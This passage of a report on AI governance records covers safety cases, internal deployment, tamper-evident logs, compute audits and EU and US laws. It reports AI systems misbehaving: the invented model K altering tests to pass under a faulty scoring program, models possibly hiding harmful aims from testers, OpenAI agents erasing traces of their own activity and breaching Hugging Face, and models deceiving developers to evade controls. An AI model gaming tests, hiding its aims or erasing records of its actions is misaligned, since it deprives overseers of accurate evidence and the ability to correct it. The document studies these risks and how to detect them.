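| K will alter tests in about 700 tasks. | It did so in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%. | The engineers' tasks resemble those in the sample. |
| A monitoring program will miss about 35 of these. | It caught 285 of 300 altered tests that staff had planted, or 95%. | Staff copied the planted tests from K's real ones, so the program should do about as well on new ones. |
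| Engineers will miss about 7 of the remaining 35. | In a trial, engineers found 40 of 50 altered tests, or 80%. | They will be as careful in ordinary work as in the trial. |
| Seven hidden faults are tolerable. | No customer uses these tools, and in a drill staff restored an earlier version within an hour. | A fault would waste time, but staff could undo the damage. |

The first three lines multiply together:

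$$10{,}000 \times 0.07 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 7$$

This multiplication assumes that engineers find altered tests that fool the program as easily as they find other altered tests. That is doubtful, because a subtle alteration may fool both. If the engineers found only half of the 35, 17 or 18 would get through. The 7% is also uncertain, because a sample of 200 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 11%. A critic can challenge each step separately, which would be much harder if the company had written only that "testing and monitoring reduce the risk to an acceptable level".

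The case also applies only to the stated setting. Giving K internet access would require a new argument, since the last line doesn't cover harm outside the company. The decision record should link to the safety case as evidence and keep its other fields, because a safety case is an argument for one answer and has no natural place to record a colleague's disagreement.

Anthropic's August report uses a similar structure for the risk that its models have harmful aims or tendencies, which it calls misalignment. Claim 3 of the eight in its argument is that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it. Two, based on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, are that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, which concern how training can produce misalignment, are that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

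None of the four is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on the four being at least partly independent, much as the calculation for K does. If a model could hide its aims from testers, the tests of earlier models and of current ones might fail for the same reason. Because the claims are numbered, a reader can at least find where the argument assumes independence.

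### OpenAI's aim and the criticism from assurance researchers

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safer RL training, which do not cover internal or external deployment. The Indian Express reported that the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the complexity of AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, in its account of the staged reviews, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases as a new process. A company can start writing safety cases before it can make them rigorous, so the later statement is compatible with the earlier one and does not show that OpenAI had reached that rigour.

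Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, who work on showing that safety-critical systems are safe, argue that AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. In the model K example, this would be like deleting the third column. The figures would look just as precise, but a reader could no longer see what had to be true for them to matter.

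Their larger objection is that AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests. In aviation, engineers also have to show that they made sound decisions throughout design and manufacture, since getting through testing without a crash doesn't prove that an aircraft is safe. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover an AI system from the start of development to retirement. They warn that a case written only to approve a release can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms what the company already intended to do.

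AI developers have a partial defence in that they have to depend on tests much more than aircraft makers do. An engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear before it is built, but nobody can reliably work out from a training plan how a large model will behave. Developers still have to explain their earlier choices. Model K altered tests at least partly because a faulty scoring program rewarded it for doing so, as Owen Pratt had warned before Garside extended the run. The safety case above deals with counting and catching altered tests, whereas one begun during training would have had to deal with the scoring program first.

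Another criticism, which Feakins and colleagues cite, comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that writing safety cases has bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone asked to show that a model is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That depends on the company rewarding staff who find a problem close to the release date.

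### Why internal deployment is the weak point

Developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before deciding whether to release them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The guide gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. A system card published at release comes too late to help anyone question those weeks of use.

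Employees may also give a model access that customers would not. IT之家 reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's staff can let internally deployed models reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. In its August report, Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from several types of misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. If that judgement is right, a record that starts at public release misses the more dangerous period.

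By July 2026, OpenAI had seen a model fail during internal use in ways that its tests before deployment had not revealed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the limited internal use of this model, which the company had trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The company made at least three decisions, each based on different evidence: to allow internal use, to pause it, and to resume it. A single summary written at the end would make it hard to tell what the company knew at each point.

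The episode is also the best argument for internal deployment. OpenAI found the failures because employees were using the model for real work, and it could withdraw access from a small group more easily than from the public. Banning internal use until testing was complete might have left the same failures for customers to find. A company can also have good reasons for keeping an unfinished model secret. But neither point justifies giving staff access without recording the decision.

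Existing policies cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when a model with High capability in cybersecurity is deployed internally at large scale. A model with High capability in biology must be protected against theft, but safeguards against misuse are required only before external deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from April 2025, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but objected that the sections on safeguards did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. Practice may be stricter than these policies, since OpenAI said in November 2026 that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

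The term "large-scale" also needs a number. Suppose 30 engineers at the invented company start using model K on 2 April, and the company extends access to 300 on 20 April. On 4 May a scheduled program begins running K overnight, and no engineer reads its work until morning. The last step adds no human users, so a record that counted only people would miss it, even though it removes a safeguard the safety case relied on. An internal entry should count automated systems as well as people, and list the tools, the permissions and the share of activity that is monitored.

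Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would describe safeguards and remaining risks, and argue that internal use is safe. They designed a single format to satisfy the rules in California, New York and the European Union. To limit the work, developers could usually focus the report on their most capable or riskiest internal model. They would mostly give information about possible threats from insiders to regulators in confidence, because publishing it could help the insiders.

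This would give internal use its own document, but the developer would still decide when a model was "substantially" more capable. As with increases in compute, each model should be compared with the last version that had a full report, so that a series of modest changes cannot add up to a large one without a new full report. The format is a risk report, so to serve as a decision record it would also need the date staff first got access and the name of the person who agreed to that access.

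### What the published documents leave out

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 accompanied one release, while the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 report assesses a type of risk across models, chiefly Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic calls "Model 2". Despite this difference, comparing them with the fields of a decision record shows which information developers are used to publishing. The entries for Anthropic follow the chapter's headings.

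| Field | GPT-5 system card | Anthropic's misalignment chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Treat the model's main reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry, and release it with safeguards | An overall assessment of risk |
| Evidence | Test results, some of them from outside testers | Evidence for eight numbered claims |
| Safeguards | Automated checks on conversations, and enforcement against accounts | Monitoring of staff use, sandboxing (isolating the model from other systems) and code review |
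| Uncertainty | No definitive proof that the model had reached High | Four limitations, including the possibility of hidden abilities |
| Options rejected | Only the implied option of not treating the model as High | No separate heading |
| Objections | Outside testers' findings | A review of the assessment by Claude |
| Owner | "We" | No separate heading |

Both documents describe tests and safeguards in detail, and OpenAI's card also applies a defined threshold. They contain much less information about who made a decision, what else that person considered, and which colleagues disagreed. This fits Samadi's complaint that system cards can give a conclusion without enough detail on how the company reached it.

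Claude's review of the risk assessment is an unusual addition, but a poor substitute for a colleague's objection. A model may notice errors that people missed, but Claude's review would matter most, and be least reliable, if Claude had the hidden harmful aims that the chapter considers.

Anthropic has published more about disagreement on other occasions. Its February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet described how one team reported on dangerous capabilities and a second team criticised the report. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided on the safety standard. In October 2025 the company published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with reviews by an internal team and by METR. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Readers could weigh the objections because the company published them,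 rather than only stating that colleagues had challenged each other.

Protecting objectors and trade secrets can justify leaving some of these fields out of a public document. OpenAI's framework allows the company to summarise or redact what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. These reasons hardly apply to the name of the executive who approved a release. They also don't prevent a company from publishing totals, such as how many times a year the chief executive rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

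A company may have information that its public card omits. OpenAI promises in its framework to keep an internal record of the advisory group's reasoning, and an assessor with access could ask for it. Some public statements also give unusually precise dates. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. An auditor could look for an internal entry from 6 August and check whether it gave the same reasons.

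A system card normally accompanies a release, so a company that withholds a model may never produce one. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause in general release does not by itself stop employees from using a model. If they continue to use it, the entry for internal deployment may be the only record of why the company considered it safe enough for them.

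## Protecting the log from alteration and omission

A decision record is usually stored on the developer's own computers, where the people it might embarrass may be able to edit it. At the invented company that trains model K, the log could mislead a later reader about RL run 7 in four ways. Somebody could change Helen Garside's entry, for instance by moving the date of Owen Pratt's objection, or remove the objection altogether. Garside could write the entry on 20 March, after the engineer had stopped the run, and date it 9 March. Or she could extend the run without recording it. Cryptography deals well with changes and removals and helps somewhat with late entries. An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to discover that an entry was never made.

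### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function computes a short code, or fingerprint, like those that identified the scanned books, and always gives the same code for the same file. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the text of the entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, $H$ is the hash function and $h_n$ is the new fingerprint, which the software stores beside the entry.

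A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, adds the day of the month to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 73 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it uses an agreed starting value, here 100.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | After the first date is changed to 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March: Pratt objects to a longer run | (6 + 100) × 73 = 7,738 | 738 | 957 |
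| 9 March: Garside approves a smaller increase | (9 + 738) × 73 = 54,531 | 531 | 518 |
| 19 March: the engineer on duty stops the run | (19 + 531) × 73 = 40,150 | 150 | 201 |

Suppose somebody changes the first date to 9 March, so that Pratt seems to have objected on the day of the decision, too late for anyone to look into the fault. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 957 for the first entry, but the log has 738. If the forger replaces 738 with 957, the second entry no longer matches, because its fingerprint, 531, was calculated from 738. Changing the second fingerprint to match then causes a mismatch in the third entry. Removing an entry from the middle also breaks the chain. For example, without Garside's approval, the last fingerprint would be 261 instead of 150.

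The toy rule ignores everything except the day and has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily alter an entry without changing any fingerprints. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which uses every character and has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, or about $10^{77}$. Nobody has found a practical way to write two different entries with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A fingerprint shows that a text has changed but not whether the change matters. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that keeps dated copies of companies' policy pages, logged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page between 4 and 5 September 2026. The service found only formatting changes, but the 64-character codes beside the two versions, which appear to be fingerprints, look completely different.

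### Lodging the fingerprint with an outsider

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the altered entry. The new sequence, 957, 518, 201, is as consistent as the original, and a computer can rebuild a chain of many thousands of entries in seconds. Deleting the most recent entry is even easier, since the entries before it still form a valid chain.

The company therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone it can't instruct, such as a regulator, an auditor or a public timestamping service. If an outsider has 150 on file, a log that ends in 201 must have changed. The outsider needs to store only this one short code, because it covers every earlier entry, and the code doesn't reveal what the entries contain. The company can also publish the fingerprint. From 1995 the American timestamping company Surety printed a fingerprint of its customers' records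 in *The New York Times* each week, which put copies in libraries where no forger could reach them all.

The more often the company sends out a fingerprint of the log, the less time a forger has. If it sends one every Friday, Garside could rewrite the entry for Monday 9 March until Friday 13 March without anyone outside knowing. If she wrote that entry on 20 March and inserted it in date order, the log would no longer match the fingerprint from 13 March. If she added it at the end, a reader would see that it was out of order, because it would follow the entry of 19 March.

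Daily lodging would narrow the gap, and for a large decision the company could lodge the entry's fingerprint immediately. An outsider could then check whether the company met Rosenbacke and colleagues' requirement that the record exist before anyone acts on the decision. If the regulator received the fingerprint on 9 March and the run passed its old limit on 10 March, the entry came first. The fingerprint cannot show when Garside decided, which may have been a week earlier.

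### Committing to a confidential entry

A company can use the same method to show later that it hasn't changed an entry it isn't ready to disclose. It lodges the entry's fingerprint now and reveals the text later, and anyone can then check that the two match. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

Short entries need an extra precaution. If an entry contained only the word "approved" or "refused", an outsider could compute the fingerprint of both words and see which one matched. The company therefore adds a long random string $r$ to the message $m$ before computing the commitment:

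$$c = H(r, m)$$

It keeps $r$ secret and reveals it along with the message. Without $r$, guessing the message doesn't help.

In Garside's entry, the run must stop if the model alters more than 10 of 200 tests. Suppose the company commits to the entry on 9 March and publishes it in September, after a newspaper has criticised the run. Readers could confirm that nobody had changed the limit once the results came in.

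A dishonest company can get around commitments in two ways. It can refuse to reveal the text or claim to have lost the random string, so a regulator needs some power to penalise a company that never opens a commitment. The company can also commit to two contradictory entries and reveal whichever looks better later. The outsider can prevent this by numbering the commitments and asking the company to account for each one.

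### The program that Ojewale and colleagues built

Ojewale and colleagues designed a system with three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters attach to the tools that engineers already use to train, test and release models. An emitter sends an event to the log when, for example, a training run starts, the software saves a new version of the model, or engineers change the share of customers who see it. People enter their decisions through a form.

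The store layer adds each event to the hash chain. In the use layer, an auditor can compare two releases or export part of the log with its fingerprints. The system can log the export too.

Their open-source program implements a small version of this in Python. Engineers who use Hugging Face's training library add a few lines to their script, and the program then records each run's settings and latest scores. Another component records requests to a running model, storing fingerprints of the questions and answers and, optionally, a short preview. Every event becomes one line in a text file. The program uses SHA-256, with the word "GENESIS" as the starting value, and a checking function replays the chain and gives the position of the first mismatch.

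As Ojewale and colleagues describe it, this program does not lodge fingerprints with an outside party, so a person with permission to rewrite the file could rebuild the whole chain or cut off its end without the checking function detecting it. Replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log only if the auditor has a fingerprint from another source, although they write that replaying it confirms this. They list stronger options in their design, including outside timestamping, a digital signature from each writer, write-once storage, and a shared ledger run by a neutral party. A company would also have to add encryption and access controls before logging anything sensitive.

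Another weakness is that the training script sends the events about its own run. This makes installation easy, but anyone who can edit the script can make it send false events. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had erased records of their own activity, deliberately or not. A monitored system must therefore not be able to write to the record or delete from it. A separate program, out of the agent's reach, has to observe and record the agent's actions.

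### Write-once storage

OpenAI's guidelines for RL training, which followed the July intrusion at Hugging Face, recommend keeping transcripts of AI agents' actions in a tamper-proof form, such as in write-once storage accounts. According to The Indian Express, the purpose is to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run.

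A write-once service stores a file and blocks any change or deletion until a set date. A hash chain can show that somebody altered an entry but can't restore the original text, which write-once storage preserves. The two methods work well together when the developer keeps the entries in write-once storage and gives the chain's latest hash to an outsider.

The protection a lock gives depends on who can remove it and how long it lasts. Some cloud services offer a version that selected administrators can override and a stricter one that nobody at the customer's company can override. If the company chooses the first, the people with override rights may report to the executive whose decision is in question. Transcripts locked for 90 days could be deleted before many lawsuits or official inquiries began.

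Storage that nobody can erase is also risky, because transcripts may contain customers' personal data or copyrighted text that the company later has to delete. The usual solution is to keep such material in a separate store and put only its fingerprint in the permanent log, as the invented company did with its book scans. The fingerprint can stay in the log after the material is deleted.

OpenAI's recommendation covers what agents did during training, so a company could follow it exactly and still keep its managers' approvals in a document that any of those managers can edit.

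Even perfect protection against alteration would preserve mistakes and lies along with accurate entries. It would have preserved the miscount of altered tests in Garside's entry.

### Finding decisions that nobody recorded

Some omissions can be detected from the log itself. Ojewale and colleagues suggest rules for risky uses, such as requiring an approval before any release. Software could then search the log for releases with no recorded approval, but this fails if nobody logged the release either.

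To find those cases, an auditor compares the log with records that the people who write it do not control. Accountants call this reconciliation. Suppose an auditor examines the invented company's use of compute in May 2026. The company rents all its chips from one cloud provider, which sends the bill directly to the auditor.

| Use of chips, May 2026 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training runs with a full entry | 1,100,000 |
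| Small experiments with a one-sentence entry | 250,000 |
| Internal use of model K | 150,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 100,000 |
| Total in the company's records | 1,600,000 |
| Total on the cloud bill | 2,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 400,000 |

If the chips are H100s running at 40% utilisation, the missing 400,000 hours amount to

$$400{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 5.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP,}$$

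more than a quarter of the original limit for RL run 7. The auditor turns next to the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to work. It lists sixteen jobs of 25,000 chip-hours each, all named "benchmark" and all started from one account. Each job was small enough to avoid a full entry, but together they were not. Payroll records show that the account belongs to an engineer on the RL team.

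She may have a good explanation. Perhaps a test kept failing and she restarted it without thinking of it as a decision. The bill may also include hours when the company had chips reserved but didn't use them. The gap is a reason to ask questions, and the auditor can now ask a particular person about particular jobs.

Some of these records are more independent of the company than others. The provider has its own reasons to bill accurately and no obvious reason to hide a training run, unless it is also an investor in the company. The scheduler belongs to the company, so an administrator might be able to edit its history, and the company's own finance department runs the payroll. A forger would need help from people in several departments, and from the provider, to make all the records agree.

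A company that owns its chips has no cloud bills to check, but it does have electricity bills. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, then 2 million chip-hours use 2,800 megawatt-hours, and the unexplained part is 560 megawatt-hours. The auditor has to estimate the power draw per chip, and a 20% error in that estimate would be as large as the whole gap. Electricity records would reveal that a supposedly empty data centre was in use, but they are too imprecise to detect a modest hidden run alongside other work.

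Payroll records can also help an auditor check deployment decisions. If the company approved model K for 300 engineers, the auditor can compare the accounts that have access with the payroll. If 340 accounts have access and 40 of them match nobody on the payroll, those 40 could belong to contractors or automated programs.

Reconciliation works only for accounts that the auditor knows about. If a subsidiary rented chips from a second provider, the payments might appear in the company's bank records, but the jobs would not appear in its scheduler. Many important decisions, such as deciding that an incident is minor or that a warning needs no reply, use no measurable resource, so reconciliation cannot show whether they were left out of the log.

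### Verifying a training run from its chips

Several researchers have proposed ways to obtain this kind of evidence from the chips themselves, which would make it harder to falsify. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a three-part system that would let a government check whether a company or another country had broken rules on large training runs.

The first part runs on the chips. While a model trains, each chip holds a portion of the model's parameters in memory. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause it briefly, copy that portion to the developer's storage, and compute a fingerprint of it. The chip would either store the fingerprint where the developer cannot change it, or sign the fingerprint and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in the parameters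 of a harmless model just before each copy was made.

In the data centre, the developer would keep a transcript of each run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. It would give inspectors fingerprints of these records, committing itself to their contents. The two sides would then test whether the transcript could have produced the parameters that the chip recorded. A fingerprint from a chip with no matching transcript would suggest that a run had been left out of the log, as the unexplained hours on the cloud bill would.

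The third part is a count of who owns which chips, which Shavit thought feasible because a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for physical tampering. They would need to examine only a small sample. Suppose the limit is $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to twice that. If the second half of the run takes 30 days, it needs at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in use for that long has a 95% chance of having recorded at least one. The chance that 63 random inspections all miss is therefore

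$$(1 - 0.038 \times 0.95)^{63} \approx 0.10.$$

Making 63 inspections a month, or about 770 a year, would catch the run nine times out of ten. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about thirty times smaller, would require more than 24,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that a staff of about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of around $10^{25}$ FLOP across ten million faster chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

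If Shavit's system worked, it could show how much compute a run used, what kind of data it used, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. It would not show who approved the run or what objections anyone had raised. Shavit presented it as a design with unsolved problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew no simple way to distinguish that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that a company had let inspectors monitor.

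Checking the transcript is also difficult. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and chips can round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest repetition may not give exactly the same parameters. Shavit later worked on this problem with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud, and in 2023 they proposed a "proof of training data". The developer gives the checker the data in the order the run used it, together with intermediate versions of the model. The checker repeats a few short stretches of the run and compares the results with those versions. The checker can also test the order of the data, because a model briefly predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If an intermediate version does no better on the data it supposedly saw last than on data that comes later in the list, the list is probably wrong.

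Such a proof could test claims like Anthropic's statement about LibGen and PiLiMi. It would be much stronger evidence than a spreadsheet, though a check that repeats only parts of the run might miss a few extra books. It also wouldn't show how the developer acquired the data. Somebody would have to handle the model and its data during the check, so developers would probably insist on doing it inside a secure facility.

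Some of the components exist. Nvidia's H100 can prove remotely that it is running software signed by the manufacturer, but recording snapshots of a model for inspectors would require much more. Choi and her colleagues tested their methods on language models far smaller than frontier models. As of the end of November 2026, no leading developer appears to have used either approach to prove to an outsider how it had trained a full-scale model. Reconciliation needs no new hardware, since most of the bills, scheduler records and payrolls already exist, but the auditor needs permission to see them.

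## Publishing, filing and keeping records under the law

An auditor checking a company's log can also compare it with the documents the company must write by law. As of early December 2026, the European Union and California have laws in force that require such documents from developers of the largest models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, although some Illinois duties start a year later.

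| Law | What the developer writes | Who receives it | By when | How long it is kept or stays valid | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets the compute threshold | European Commission | Two weeks after meeting it, or after learning that it will | No period set | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Ready when the model goes on the market | Ten years, under the code of practice | Same |
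| EU code of practice | Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | When the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases | Ten years | None of its own, but the act's fines apply to the duties behind it |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework | The public | Review every year; publish changes within 30 days | Five years for text removed from the public version | \$1 million per violation |
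| California, SB 53 | Transparency report | The public | On or before release | Five years for text removed from the public version | Same |
| California, SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No period set | Same |
| California, SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | No period set | Same |
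| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework, disclosure statement, incident reports | The public for the framework; a new state office for the rest | Statement before working on a model in the state; incidents within 72 hours | Statement renewed at least every two years | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework, summaries on internal use, incident reports, yearly audit report | The public for the framework and audit; state authorities for the rest | Incidents within 72 hours; audit report within 30 days | Audit report: while the model is deployed, plus five years | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations |

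### What Europe requires

A developer can calculate a training run's compute from the plan, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission may begin before training starts. The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must give reasons, and the Commission can reject them.

The technical documentation must cover the model's size and design, the origin of its data, and the compute and energy used to build the model. It must also explain the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. The AI Office sees this document only if it asks, so these reasons may stay inside the company until a problem prompts a request.

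The code of practice comes closest to requiring a decision record. In the Model Report, a company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether outside advice informed the decision. The Model Report has no set place for rejected options, or for an objection like Owen Pratt's. The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, but they can choose another way to do so.

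It is less clear how far the European rules cover a company's internal development and use of models. The act's duties mostly depend on a developer putting a model on the market, although the code calls for signatories to assess risks during development too. Maheshwari and colleagues read the code as requiring reports on the risks of internal use. A developer that kept a model entirely internal could dispute that it had to give anyone a Model Report.

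A Model Report can also go out of date. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Because releases can be delayed, a company that skips an update for the last reason should record the expected release date, so that readers can tell when the exception no longer applied.

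### What California requires

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. The law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Most of the duties, and all of the civil penalties, apply only to "large" developers, those with more than \$500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous year.

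The transparency report mainly covers results. Every covered developer must state the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The developer must give reasons when it materially changes its framework or redacts a document, but not when it releases a model.

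Under California's law, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, so giving it to employees does not trigger a transparency report. But the safety framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively". Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, but it might be breaking its own framework, which the law also penalises.

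The public will not see these summaries. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure duties and cut the maximum penalty from \$10 million to \$1 million. The legislature's stated reason for secrecy was that releasing such information could threaten public safety, and a detailed account of an unreleased model's hacking capabilities might well do so. Still, the state's yearly public reports will cover only safety incidents and employees' complaints, in anonymous form, and do not have to include even the number of internal-use summaries.

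The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which for this law means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over \$1 billion in property damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting. This seems right under most of the definition, since nobody was hurt. The deception clause is more open to dispute, because the July test was meant to measure hacking. The European code's list of serious incidents is wider and includes some serious cybersecurity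 breaches that injure nobody.

SB 53 also creates a written record of some objections. A large developer has to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It then has to tell the person who made the report each month how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. Every quarter, it has to share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Pratt's warning that a faulty scoring program was teaching a model to cheat would probably not have qualified, because the problem he described falls far short of a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety.

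The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with \$20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is \$600 million in Europe and \$1 million per violation in California. A company might worry more about the publicity or having to give evidence in court.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the version enacted in 2025, so summaries of the earlier text are now unreliable. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the replacement is closer to California's law. It adopted the \$500 million revenue test and cut the penalties from \$10 million and \$30 million to \$1 million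 and \$3 million. The final law also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The wording of the two laws still differs in places. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, while the New York text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company could more easily defend a vague description of its release reviews in California.

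New York also requires a filing before release. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. Unlike the register McKernon and colleagues proposed, this rule covers a model used only by a company's own staff, if some of the work happens in the state. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, an unofficial summary of the bill, describes confidential quarterly reports on risks from internal use, much like California's.

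Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in early July 2026. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own "use" of a model as well as deployment. Large developers will have to send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of their internal-use assessments, and report incidents to that agency and the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The state disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

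Illinois differs from the other states mainly in requiring a yearly outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the rules for publishing and keeping the audit report. Neither New York nor Illinois appears to require a developer to publish its reasons for a particular training run or release.

### One decision under these laws

The invented model K shows how much can fall outside these rules. Its training compute is $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so Helen Garside's decision to extend RL run 7 would produce no filing in any of the three American states. In Europe, the company had to notify the Commission when it learned that K would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP, which was before the extension. The rise from $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ does not require a second notice. If the company later sells K in Europe and follows the code, its Model Report will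 have to justify putting K on the market, but it could do so without mentioning that Garside extended the run over Pratt's objection.

Now suppose K were ten times larger and the company's revenue exceeded \$500 million. Extending the run would still not be a deployment under California's law. The company again widens internal access in three steps between 2 April and 4 May. The last step lets the model run overnight with nobody watching. If the company sends its quarterly summary on 30 June, the state first reads about these steps almost three months after the first, and a single summary may cover all three.

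The company could also comply without naming Garside, because California requires it to describe its governance but not to name who made each decision. A decision record would make these legal documents quicker to write and easier to check, but keeping one is voluntary.

### Federal proposals and a framework the public cannot read

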